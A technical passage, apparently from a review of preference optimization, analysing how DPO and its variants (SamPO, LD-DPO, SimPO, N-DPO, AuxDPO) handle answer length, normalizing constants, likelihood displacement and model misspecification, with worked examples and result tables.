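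SamPO may still be useful, whatever its effect on length. In a test with a 72-billion-parameter model based on Qwen1.5, human annotators found 78.2 percent of answers acceptable after SamPO training, compared with 72.0 percent after DPO training.

### LD-DPO gives the extra tokens less weight

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame the loss for a different reason. They calculate how quickly it changes with the probability of each answer, and find that the ratio of the two rates is

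π_θ(y_l|x) / π_θ(y_w|x).

If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is ten times as sensitive to the preferred answer's probability as to the rejected one's. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by at most one, so long answers usually have much lower probabilities. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO concentrates on the longer answer. The model learns to write at length when that answer is preferred, and learns to avoid it when it is rejected, but doesn't necessarily learn to write the shorter one instead.

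This argument is flawed because it relies on absolute changes in probability. Raising a probability of 0.01 by 1 percent of its value changes it by 0.0001, while lowering a probability of 0.1 by 1 percent changes it by 0.001. The loss is ten times as sensitive to the smaller probability, but the change is a tenth as large, so the effect on the loss is the same. DPO's gradient gives the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities equal and opposite weights. The sensitivity ratio therefore does not show that DPO favors long answers.

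LD-DPO keeps the full probability of every token up to the length of the shorter answer. It raises the probability of each later token to a power between 0 and 1, which we call the tail weight. A tail weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.5, and one answer has four tokens while the other has two. The answers' probabilities are then 1/16 and 1/4. With a tail weight of 0.5, the last two tokens of the longer answer together count as 0.5 instead of 0.25, so its adjusted probability is 1/8. With a tail weight of 0, its adjusted probability is 1/4, the same as the shorter answer's.

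LD-DPO handles the constant β log Z(x) better than SamPO does. It counts both answers in full up to the length of the shorter one, so the constant still cancels if the reference policy's probabilities get the same weights. The telescoping sum then leaves only a share of V, the best value still reachable, at that point in the longer answer.

#### Results in six settings

Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent, followed by average answer lengths in tokens. The length-penalty column refers to Park and colleagues' method.

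| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | Length penalty | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.6 (220) | 6.7 (266) | 7.6 (198) | 8.8 (259) | 10.4 (208) |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 23.5 (452) | 25.5 (487) | 26.3 (461) | 26.1 (484) | 28.2 (449) |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 8.4 (167) | 12.6 (235) | 12.2 (155) | 14.6 (200) | 16.8 (144) |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 38.3 (326) | 40.2 (393) | 41.1 (318) | 40.8 (368) | 44.0 (308) |
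| Qwen2 7B, base | 7.6 (173) | 10.2 (204) | 8.8 (168) | 10.9 (187) | 12.1 (155) |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 34.1 (373) | 35.6 (437) | 38.9 (365) | 37.1 (399) | 40.9 (356) |

DPO lengthened the answers of all six models, and all three alternatives produced shorter answers than DPO. LD-DPO had the highest win rate in every row, with answers 8 to 39 percent shorter than DPO's. The researchers tried ten tail weights but report only one setting for the length penalty, so some of LD-DPO's lead may come from tuning. The best tail weights for the chat and instruct models were between 0.3 and 0.6. Ignoring the extra tokens completely gave worse results, presumably because they also contain information about quality.

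A further test on Llama 3 8B Instruct is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' explanation that long outputs come mainly from long preferred answers. Reducing the weight of extra tokens only in preferred answers shortened the model's output from 393 to 352 tokens, and doing so only in rejected answers shortened it to 351. Reducing the weight in rejected answers may slow the rate at which training separates a short preferred answer from a long rejected one. The pair would then keep a high weight for longer, and the model would learn more from the short answer.

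The two studies also report different effects of DPO on the length of this model's answers. Lu and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback too, and its answers on the same benchmark averaged 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after. Liu and colleagues found an increase of 21 percent. The DPO loss sums log-ratios in both studies, so the summing alone does not determine whether a model's answers get longer.

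### Answers unlike the training data

Park and colleagues favor the third explanation. They measured how length related to implicit reward in models trained with beta at 0.1 and several penalties. They found little or no correlation on the dataset's answers, and a negative one when the penalty was strong. On answers the trained policies generated, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variance in implicit reward. They conclude that the implicit reward develops a length bias outside the training data and that the policy exploits it.

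Some of this contrast may come from the way an implicit reward works. Suppose that the model chooses between two equally good words at every position. The reference policy picks each half the time, and the trained policy picks one of them 75 percent of the time. Training has not changed how long the answers are. On the trained policy's answers, the average log-ratio per token is

0.75 · log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.5) = 0.131.

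A 100-token answer therefore totals 13.1 on average, and a 200-token answer totals 26.2. The reference policy's answers average −0.144 per token, so longer ones have lower totals. The same policy has opposite length biases depending on where the answers came from, although it has learned nothing about length.

The average log-ratio at each token of the policy's own answers is a KL divergence, which is never negative. We should therefore expect longer answers in these samples to have higher implicit rewards, unless training has made long answers less likely. A correlation between length and implicit reward here does not prove that the policy writes more because doing so raises the reward.

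The regression also pools answers to different prompts, and the implicit reward omits a different β log Z(x) for each prompt, so some of the variation may come from the prompts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's average from both the rewards and the lengths. They show why with a published method for removing length bias from explicit reward models. On AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation within prompts rose to 0.116.

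Length penalties did not remove the relationship that Park and colleagues found in 2024 between answer length and implicit reward. In a 2026 review of those results, Lamparth and colleagues report that length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variance in implicit reward in 11 of 12 penalized settings, even though the answers had become shorter. We would expect this if the correlation comes partly from summing log-ratios on the policy's own answers.

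Better evidence for drift comes from beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and extends the most probable ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding from *From r to Q* that summaries became extremely long when the search used more than five beams on a DPO-trained policy. The policy was fixed, so neither the labels nor the loss had changed. The same happened with a policy trained by PPO, which suggests drift is not specific to DPO. But chatbots usually sample their answers, so this result may not explain why those answers are ordinarily wordy.

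#### Separating the explanations

A cleaner experiment would start with pairs in which the longer answer wins half the time and preferred and rejected answers have the same average length. Researchers would train one model with DPO and another with LD-DPO or SamPO, then check whether each model's answers got longer. If neither model's did, the labels would be the likely cause of longer answers after training on ordinary data. If only the DPO model's did, the summed score would be the likely cause, and if both did, drift would be more plausible. Measuring how training changes the probability of stopping at each position would also be more informative than correlating length with implicit reward.

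### When a length penalty creates another bias

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty can make a model worse even if it shortens answers. Rewards often depend on several superficial features that tend to occur together, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. If training stops rewarding one, the model can still exploit the others. They call this reward bias substitution.

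They illustrate this with a reward that depends on length, confidence and true quality. Suppose each feature has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, length has a coefficient of 1 in the reward, and beta is 1. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.3, then removing length from the reward raises the optimal policy's average confidence by 0.3. If longer answers also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.2, removing length lowers average quality by 0.2.

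This pattern appeared in runs that trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and an explicit reward model. The table compares runs with no length penalty and runs with the strongest penalty tested.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the model saved words by leaving out expressions of doubt, and that reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores. Agreement with the user did not change significantly, although they had expected it might. In a separate analysis of 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users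 had judged to be at fault, replies that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

A fixed set of test answers cannot reliably reveal such a substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases with the same rewards and test answers but different reference policies. The correction succeeds in one case and succeeds with a side effect in another. In the other two it lowers true quality, and in one of these it also shifts to another bias. Measurements on the test answers are identical in all four cases, so researchers have to examine the answers the trained policy writes. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed measured enough other features of those answers to rule out a substitution.

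The argument extends to DPO because, at the optimum, Park and colleagues' method gives the same policy as reinforcement learning with the penalty subtracted from the reward. But the GRPO experiment does not show that DPO models trained with a length penalty become overconfident in practice. Park and colleagues measured length, win rate and KL divergence, none of which shows whether a shorter answer left out a justified doubt.

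## What dividing by length assumes

Developers can divide an answer's score by its number of tokens instead of subtracting a penalty for each token. The loss then compares averages rather than sums. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) notes that DPO as published does not do this. The change is easy to overlook. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) points out that Hugging Face's software averages in its version of IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, although the paper that introduced IPO did not discuss averaging.

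The normalizing constant cancels in DPO because both answers' rewards contain the same term, β log Z(x). Dividing each reward by the length of its answer makes these terms unequal when the lengths differ, so they no longer cancel.

### Two losses that compare averages

Length-normalized DPO changes nothing except the division. With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, its loss is

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w)/|y_w| − r̂(x, y_l)/|y_l|).

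Suppose a 100-token preferred answer has an implicit reward of 4 and a 400-token rejected answer has an implicit reward of 8. The DPO margin is 4 − 8 = −4, so the pair is ordered wrongly. Dividing each reward by the answer's length gives a margin of 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, so the pair is ordered correctly.

The division also changes the weight of each token in the gradient. DPO weights every token in a pair equally, whereas the normalized loss weights a token in the 100-token answer four times as much as a token in the 400-token answer.

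Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also remove the reference policy. Their loss is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ).

*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* argues that training should compare the policy's own probabilities, because a chatbot writes its answers using the policy alone. The paper also reports that, in a model trained with DPO, the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability under the policy in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly.

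The fixed number γ (gamma) is a target margin. A pair's weight in the gradient falls to one half only when the preferred answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's by γ. In the four main experiments, the best γ was between 0.3 and 1.6, with β at 2 or 2.5. With γ at 1.6 and β at 2, reaching the margin requires the preferred answer's average log-probability to be 0.8 higher, so its typical token must be about 2.2 times as probable as the typical token in the rejected answer.

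DPO also has a target margin, but the reference policy sets it separately for each pair. Meng and colleagues show this by rearranging the DPO loss so that β log π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_ref(y_l|x) appears where SimPO's loss has γ, a single number used for all pairs.

SimPO has no reference policy, so only dividing by length removes the gap in total log-probability between short and long answers. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, answers of 100 and 400 tokens have totals of −100 and −400. DPO removes most of this gap by subtracting the reference policy's totals, which are usually similar to those of the policy being trained.

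With γ at zero, SimPO is length-normalized DPO with a reference policy that makes every token equally likely. That policy has the same average log-probability for every answer, so the reference term cancels when two answers are compared. The algebra below therefore also applies to SimPO.

### What remains of the constant

In DPO's derivation, the full reward is r̂(x, y) + β log Z(x). Dividing each answer's reward by its length and subtracting gives

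r(x, y_w)/|y_w| − r(x, y_l)/|y_l| = r̂(x, y_w)/|y_w| − r̂(x, y_l)/|y_l| + β log Z(x) · (1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|).

The last term is missing from the normalized loss. It is zero only if the answers are equally long or Z(x) is 1, even though both answers are to the same prompt. If β log Z(x) is 2, the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, the leftover term is

2 · (0.01 − 0.0025) = 0.015.

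The leftover term is only 1 to 5 percent of SimPO's target margins, but it can be large relative to the implicit rewards, because the division shrinks those too. An implicit reward of 2 for the 100-token answer contributes 0.02 to the margin, and the leftover term is three quarters of that.

Developers usually raise β to make up for the smaller averages, and the leftover term then grows too. Suppose β rises from 0.1 to 5 and the rewards rise by the same factor, which leaves the optimal policy and Z(x) unchanged. The answer's contribution grows from 0.02 to 1, and the leftover term from 0.015 to 0.75. At the start of training, a term of 0.75 would lower the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.32. We therefore can't ignore the term just because the lengths in its denominators are large.

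When β log Z(x) is positive, the term is positive for pairs where the shorter answer won and negative for pairs where the longer answer won. Omitting it gives too much weight to pairs where the shorter answer won and too little to the others. This may push the model toward short answers, although nobody has isolated that effect in the experiments below.

Dividing by length also makes the reward's absolute level matter, which it does not in ordinary DPO. Adding 10 to both rewards raises the 100-token answer's average by 0.1 and the 400-token answer's by 0.025. Dropping the leftover term means assuming that the true reward is at the level where Z(x) equals 1, and nothing in people's judgments suggests that it is.

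### Constants that enter once per step

If the same constant enters a score once for every step, dividing by the number of steps leaves one copy in each score. The constants then cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, as in DMPO's derivation.

Dividing by length can therefore remove a leftover term or create one, depending on how often the constant appears in the sum. For an ordinary answer it appears once, because the constants for later tokens cancel when the sum telescopes. Dividing it by the number of tokens then creates a mismatch that DPO did not have.

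### If people judge average quality

We can avoid the leftover term by assuming something else about the reward. Grinsztajn and colleagues derive the normalized loss from a different training goal, in three steps:

1. They average the reference policy, replacing each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one.
2. They find the best policy for the reward R, with the averaged policy as the reference.
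3. They undo the averaging to get back a policy that can write text.

The resulting policy satisfies

R(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) now combines the normalizing constants from all three steps. The length divides the log-ratio but not the constant, so β log Z(x) cancels for answers of any length. If people choose between answers according to R, length-normalized DPO is exact.

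R is then a kind of average quality, because it equals an average over tokens plus a constant for the prompt. To see what this goal does to a model, we can solve the equation for the policy:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(|y| · [R(x, y) − β log Z(x)]/β).

Ordinary training with a KL penalty would produce the same policy if the reward were |y| · [R(x, y) − β log Z(x)]. This reward is the answer's length multiplied by its average quality, R(x, y), minus a threshold for the prompt, β log Z(x). If two answers have the same quality, the longer one gains more probability when that quality is above the threshold and loses more when it is below.

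These differences can be large, even though the loss looks neutral about length. If β is 5 and two equally good answers each have an R that exceeds the threshold by 0.1, the optimal policy makes a 100-token answer 7.4 times as likely as before and a 400-token answer about 3,000 times as likely. DPO's optimal policy would multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

Malladi's *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) gives a different justification for dividing by length when a language model labels the data. Language model judges often give higher rewards to longer answers, so Malladi assumes that the judge's reward is the answer's length times an average reward per token, and that developers want their model to learn only the average. Learning the average resembles reinforcement learning methods that maximize average reward, which are useful for tasks with no fixed end. Malladi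 cautions that the derivation is informal and that these averages may not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Dividing the model's score by length also does not remove length bias from the judge's labels, which still depend on total reward. Suppose a 100-token answer averages a reward of 0.02 per token and a 400-token answer averages 0.01. Their totals are 2 and 4. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, it prefers the longer answer 88 percent of the time, and the normalized loss then trains the model to give that answer the higher average, even though its true average is lower.

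### Why beta has to change

If both answers have L tokens, the normalized loss with coefficient β is identical to the DPO loss with coefficient β/L. A developer who divides by length but leaves β at 0.1 is training on 300-token answers with an effective β of about 0.0003. Even if the preferred answer's total log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 30, a factor of about 10 trillion in relative probability, the margin is only 0.01. The pair's weight stays close to 0.5, and training keeps pushing their log-ratios apart. Comparing this run with ordinary DPO at a β of 0.1 would mostly measure the effect of changing β.

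A reasonable starting point is to multiply β by the typical answer length, which roughly matches what researchers have done. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts and searched for the best β with and without averaging. Averaging raised the best β from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO, both a factor of 30. (They report a factor of ten in their main text, but their list of best values gives 30.) For comparison, the Reddit summaries that Park and colleagues measured averaged 35 to 38 tokens.

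No single value of β reproduces DPO's balance on every pair, because β/|y| is larger for short answers than for long ones. A fair test should therefore search over β for both losses rather than convert one value into the other. Similarly, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, mentioned above, reports that researchers usually test these algorithms with different training recipes, and it gives every method the same tuning parameter to make the comparison fairer.

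The learning rate needs the same care. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO, raising the learning rate from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ increased the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.8 to 53.7 percent but cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9 to 57.4 percent. Most reported differences between DPO and its variants are smaller than the effect of this change in learning rate.

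### Results with and without the division

The best-known evidence for length normalization comes from the 2024 study of SimPO. Meng and colleagues removed length normalization and the target margin from SimPO, one at a time, and later added each to DPO. They used two versions of Mistral 7B, training the base version on various other models' answers and the instruct version on its own answers, which a reward model had ranked. The table gives length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

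| Loss | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO, no division by length | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO, γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO, divided by length | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO, with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

SimPO clearly needs to divide by length, as we would expect, because it has no reference policy to offset the longer answer's lower total log-probability. We can infer little from this result about DPO, where dividing by length raised the score by 5.9 points for the base model and lowered it by 5.1 points for the instruct model.

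Removing the division by length hurt SimPO even when answers got shorter. The base model's answers became 26 percent longer on average, while the instruct model's became 6 percent shorter, yet the instruct model's win rate fell further than the base model's. Meng and colleagues found that removing the division produced repetitive text.

Dividing by length reduced but did not eliminate the dependence of SimPO's score on length. On held-out answers, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without the division and 0.34 with it. *REFA* (2024) argues that in losses without a reference policy, the usual length normalization leaves a subtler shortcut based on length.

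Meng and colleagues attribute the mixed results for DPO to answer lengths in the data. Preferred answers tended to be longer than rejected ones in the base model's data, but the two had similar lengths in the instruct model's data. Normalization may therefore help when length strongly predicts which answer is preferred and hurt when it does not. Two models are too few to establish this, especially since the datasets also differed in who wrote the answers.

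A more recent experiment fits the same pattern. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the starting model to choose the better of two answers and record its attention to each token when it outputs its choice. Their loss gives more weight to the log-ratios of tokens that receive more attention. The weights in each answer add up to its length, so the score is still a sum. To test normalization, they made the weights add up to one and raised β from 0.005 to 2, a factor of 400, which is slightly more than the average answer length of about 360 tokens. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

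| Benchmark | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected win rate (percent) | 60.77 | 62.00 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate (percent) | 58.29 | 55.69 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (percent) | 52.06 | 44.59 |
| MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |

Averaging did slightly better on the measure that corrects for length and worse on the other three. The preferred answers in this dataset averaged 357 tokens and the rejected ones 366, so length was again a weak clue to the label. But the experiment tested attention-weighted scores on one model, with a single reported β for the averaged version, so the result may not carry over to ordinary DPO.

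Huang and colleagues suspect that the normalized loss maximizes an answer's average reward per token even when this lowers its total reward. Their normalized objective also averages the KL penalty over tokens. The same change in an answer's total log-probability then adds a smaller penalty if the answer is long, so the policy can move further from the reference on long answers. The formula for the optimal policy above depends on length in the same way.

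Grinsztajn and colleagues found that during the first one and a half passes through the data, models trained with averaging wrote summaries that scored higher for their length than those from ordinary DPO and IPO. The scores came from the same reward model that had labeled the training pairs. By the end of the second pass, the models trained with averaging were writing longer summaries than the ordinary ones, and more of their summaries ended in long runs of punctuation, which happened less often with ordinary DPO and IPO.

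Some researchers now use length normalization by default. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, apply it throughout, citing a study by Ahrabian and colleagues that found it better than ordinary DPO. Wu and Echarghaoui did not run ordinary DPO, so their results cannot confirm this. They also measured accuracy by whether the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability, which favors a loss based on averages.

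In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) also used length-normalized DPO, to train a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model before reinforcement learning. They used 140 updates of 128 pairs and a β of 5, which for a 10,000-token answer corresponds to a β of 0.0005 in ordinary DPO. They divided by length so that training would favor neither short nor long answers.

The model's answers nevertheless became 19 to 59 percent longer on the seven benchmarks. With a limit of about 131,000 tokens, its accuracy rose on all seven, by 4.2 to 9.5 percentage points. With half that limit, accuracy fell on four of them, probably because more answers were cut off before they reached a result. The longer answers are consistent with the formula for the optimal policy, but they could also come from the training data. The model was trained on the mathematics part of Olmo 3's preference pairs, in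 which a much larger model wrote the preferred answers. Prignano and colleagues report no run with ordinary DPO, so their results show that the normalized loss can work well in a large training program, but not that dividing by length was the reason.

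## Why a shared prompt is not always enough

When DPO compares two whole answers to the same prompt, without dividing their scores by length, the normalizing constant cancels exactly. The trained policy can still differ from the optimal one, because the derivation also assumes that the comparisons cover the answers the model could give, that the model can represent any policy, and that people's choices are equally noisy on every prompt.

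### Answers that no comparison links

If people compare A with B and B with C, adding the two reward gaps gives the gap between A and C. Longer chains work the same way. But if people compare only A with B and C with D, no chain links the two pairs, so no number of labels on them can show whether A is better than C.

Suppose A beats B 88 percent of the time and C beats D equally often, so both reward gaps are 2. Let beta be 1, and let the reference policy give each answer a probability of 25 percent. A policy that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 44, 6, 44 and 6 percent fits the labels perfectly. So does one that gives them 79, 11, 9 and 1 percent.

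An unknown constant added to the rewards is harmless if it is the same for every answer to the prompt, but not if it applies to only some of them. For example, adding 3 to the rewards of C and D alone would raise their combined share under the optimal policy from 50 to 95 percent.

Preference datasets contain very few links between pairs of answers to the same prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) counts the pairs in two public training sets. In HelpSteer2, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts had a single pair of answers, and the other had two unlinked pairs. In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts had a single pair. For most prompts, the labels therefore give one reward gap and don't link any other answer the model could write to that pair.

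A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows the same gap. If the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β).

For an answer that never appears in the data, the fraction is 0/0. How the model treats such an answer depends on how the network generalizes.

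Sampling more answers per prompt does not help if developers keep only the extremes. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies datasets whose preferred answer is the best of N samples. As N grows, if the rejected answer is chosen at random, the comparisons for a prompt all come to share the same best answer. If the rejected answer is the worst sample, they shrink to a single pair, the best and worst answers. In experiments for *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), choosing rejected answers to improve the links between answers raised accuracy only when the reward gaps were large.

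### How both answers can lose probability

DPO tends to make both answers in a pair less probable, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The table shows how the loss allows this. People have compared A with B, but C and D are not in the data. All numbers are percentages.

| Policy | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) | D (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
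| A gains from every other answer | 80 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| A gains only what B loses | 48.8 | 1.2 | 25 | 25 |
| A and B both lose | 20 | 0.5 | 79 | 0.5 |

The last three policies make A about 40 times as probable as B, up from 4 times in the reference policy. With beta at 1, the margin is log 10, or 2.30, and the loss is 0.095 for all three. If C is a harmful answer, the last policy is much worse than the others, but its loss is the same.

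*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the probability of the rejected answer, B, toward zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer, A. The missing comparisons allow displacement, a fall in A's probability, but do not by themselves cause it. If every answer had its own adjustable score, a step on this pair would raise A's score, lower B's and leave the others alone, so A's probability would always rise. In a real network, answers share parameters, so lowering B can lower A too when their text is similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue and notes that recent work has linked it to pairs of similar answers.

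Pan and colleagues present a theorem that can't be true in general. It states that gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves the probability of an unseen answer unchanged, which would seem to rule out displacement. But probabilities sum to one, so any change in the total for A and B must change the total for C and D. Their practical point still holds, because the loss has no term that raises the probability of a good answer missing from the data. In their experiments, improving the quality of the preferred answers consistently improved the model, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference.

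Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show how large the fall could be. Suppose the KL penalty covered only the answers in the dataset, so that moving probability to unseen answers cost nothing. Let r_max be the highest reward of any unseen answer, and suppose no seen answer exceeds it. The best policy then gives each seen answer a probability of

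π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp([r(x, y) − r_max]/β − 1).

The exponent is at most −1, so every seen answer's probability is at most 1/e (about 37 percent) of its reference probability. But the difference between two seen answers' implicit rewards still equals their true reward gap, so this goal leads to the same DPO loss as the intended one. The result shows only that the loss cannot exclude this policy, not that training will reach it.

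Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, uses a different penalty that is lowest when an answer keeps its reference probability. The loss then divides beta by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its reference probability, so the coefficient grows as a preferred answer becomes less likely. Under the same assumptions, the probability of the seen answers no longer has to fall by a fixed factor, but it still cannot rise. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries with this method and report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance.

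Cho and colleagues instead replace the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. The mixture cannot reach zero, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. If the loss on a single pair never rises, the preferred answer keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability, where λ is the current policy's share of the mixture.

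### N-DPO holds the seen answers' total steady

Im and colleagues' method, N-DPO (July 2026), adds a penalty for changing the total probability of the two seen answers. Without an adjustment for length, the penalty is

λ · (log[(π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)) / (π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x))])²,

where λ sets its strength. In the table above, it is zero when A gains only what B loses, and 0.79λ when both lose. It is also 0.24λ when A gains from every other answer, which would be the right outcome if A were better than C and D. The penalty therefore supplies a cautious default for the unseen answers, not information about them.

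The DPO loss does not determine how the model divides its probability between seen and unseen answers. Im and colleagues attribute displacement to a lack of normalization in the implicit reward, but the model's output is always normalized.

The published version also adjusts for length by replacing each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This makes training more stable, but the method no longer preserves the pair's total probability. Suppose two 100-token answers each start with a geometric mean of 0.5, and training changes these means to 0.6 and 0.4. The means still sum to 1, so the penalty is zero, but the pair's total probability has risen by a factor of about 41 million.

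The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (in percent), then the average change from the starting model on seven knowledge and reasoning tests (in points).

| Starting model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Change on tests, DPO | Change on tests, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
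| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |

N-DPO did better in every comparison. (The paper reports that the Llama win rate rose by more than 20 percent, but these scores show a 15 percent increase.) Adding the same penalty to SimPO raised the win rate on OLMo but lowered it slightly on Mistral and Llama.

N-DPO also divides the DPO score by length, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. In a separate test, win rates were 0.7 to 1.9 points lower with the division alone than with both the division and the penalty. N-DPO's scores in that test differ from those above, so we can't use it to calculate how much each change contributed. On Llama, the version without the penalty reached 28.5 percent, which suggests that dividing by length produced much of the improvement there.

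A small number of tokens caused much of the displacement. After DPO on Llama, most per-token log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each answer was typically about −10. This may explain how a model's own answers can improve while the preferred answers in its training data become less likely. N-DPO moved these outliers closer to zero on Llama, but not on Mistral. There, the log-ratios of the 5 percent of tokens counted as outliers averaged −6.0 after N-DPO and −4.1 after DPO, perhaps because the N-DPO run used three times the learning rate.

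### When the model cannot represent the reward

Even if the comparisons link every answer and the labels are unlimited, DPO can still fail when no setting of the model's parameters gives the right implicit rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, the October 2025 paper that questioned whether a network can represent every distribution over answers, analyzes the consequences.

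We can treat a reward function as a point in a space with one coordinate for each possible answer to each prompt. As training adjusts the parameters, the model's implicit reward moves along a surface in this space. The surface has at most as many dimensions as the model has parameters, far fewer than the number of possible answers, so the true reward usually lies off it. DPO then picks the point on the surface that minimizes

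Σ n(y, y′) · KL(p*(y, y′) ‖ p_θ(y, y′)),

summed over all pairs. Here n is how often a pair was sampled, p* is the true chance that y beats y′, and p_θ is the chance the model predicts. If the true preferences can be matched exactly, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which pairs the model fits well and which it gets wrong.

#### Three answers and one parameter

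The paper's smallest counterexample has a single prompt and three answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to

exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1.

The model starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. With beta at 1, the implicit reward of y₁ exceeds that of y₃ by θ, and the implicit reward of y₂ exceeds that of y₃ by −θ. The true reward gaps are 1 and 2, respectively. No value of θ can match both, because θ and −θ cannot both be positive.

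The paper proves the failure for a large beta, but the gaps in this example are exact for any beta. The table shows the result of DPO training on different mixtures of pairs.

| Training data | θ | y₁ (reward 2) | y₂ (reward 3) | y₃ (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Nearly all pairs are y₁ and y₃ | 1.00 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
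| Equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Nearly all pairs are y₁ and y₂ | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Best policy under the KL penalty | −0.99 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

When most of the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, DPO correctly learns that y₁ is the better of the two. But raising the probability of y₁ in this model lowers that of y₂, the best answer, so y₂ becomes the least likely and the average reward falls below its starting value. This happens even though the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, training reaches the lowest possible loss, and the reference policy gives every answer a reasonable probability.

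RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward in this way. It can always keep the starting policy, which has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the penalized objective must have at least as high an average reward.

#### AuxDPO adds room for the missing reward

The paper's correction, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number δ to the implicit reward of each answer, so the margin becomes

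r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + δ(x, y_w) − δ(x, y_l).

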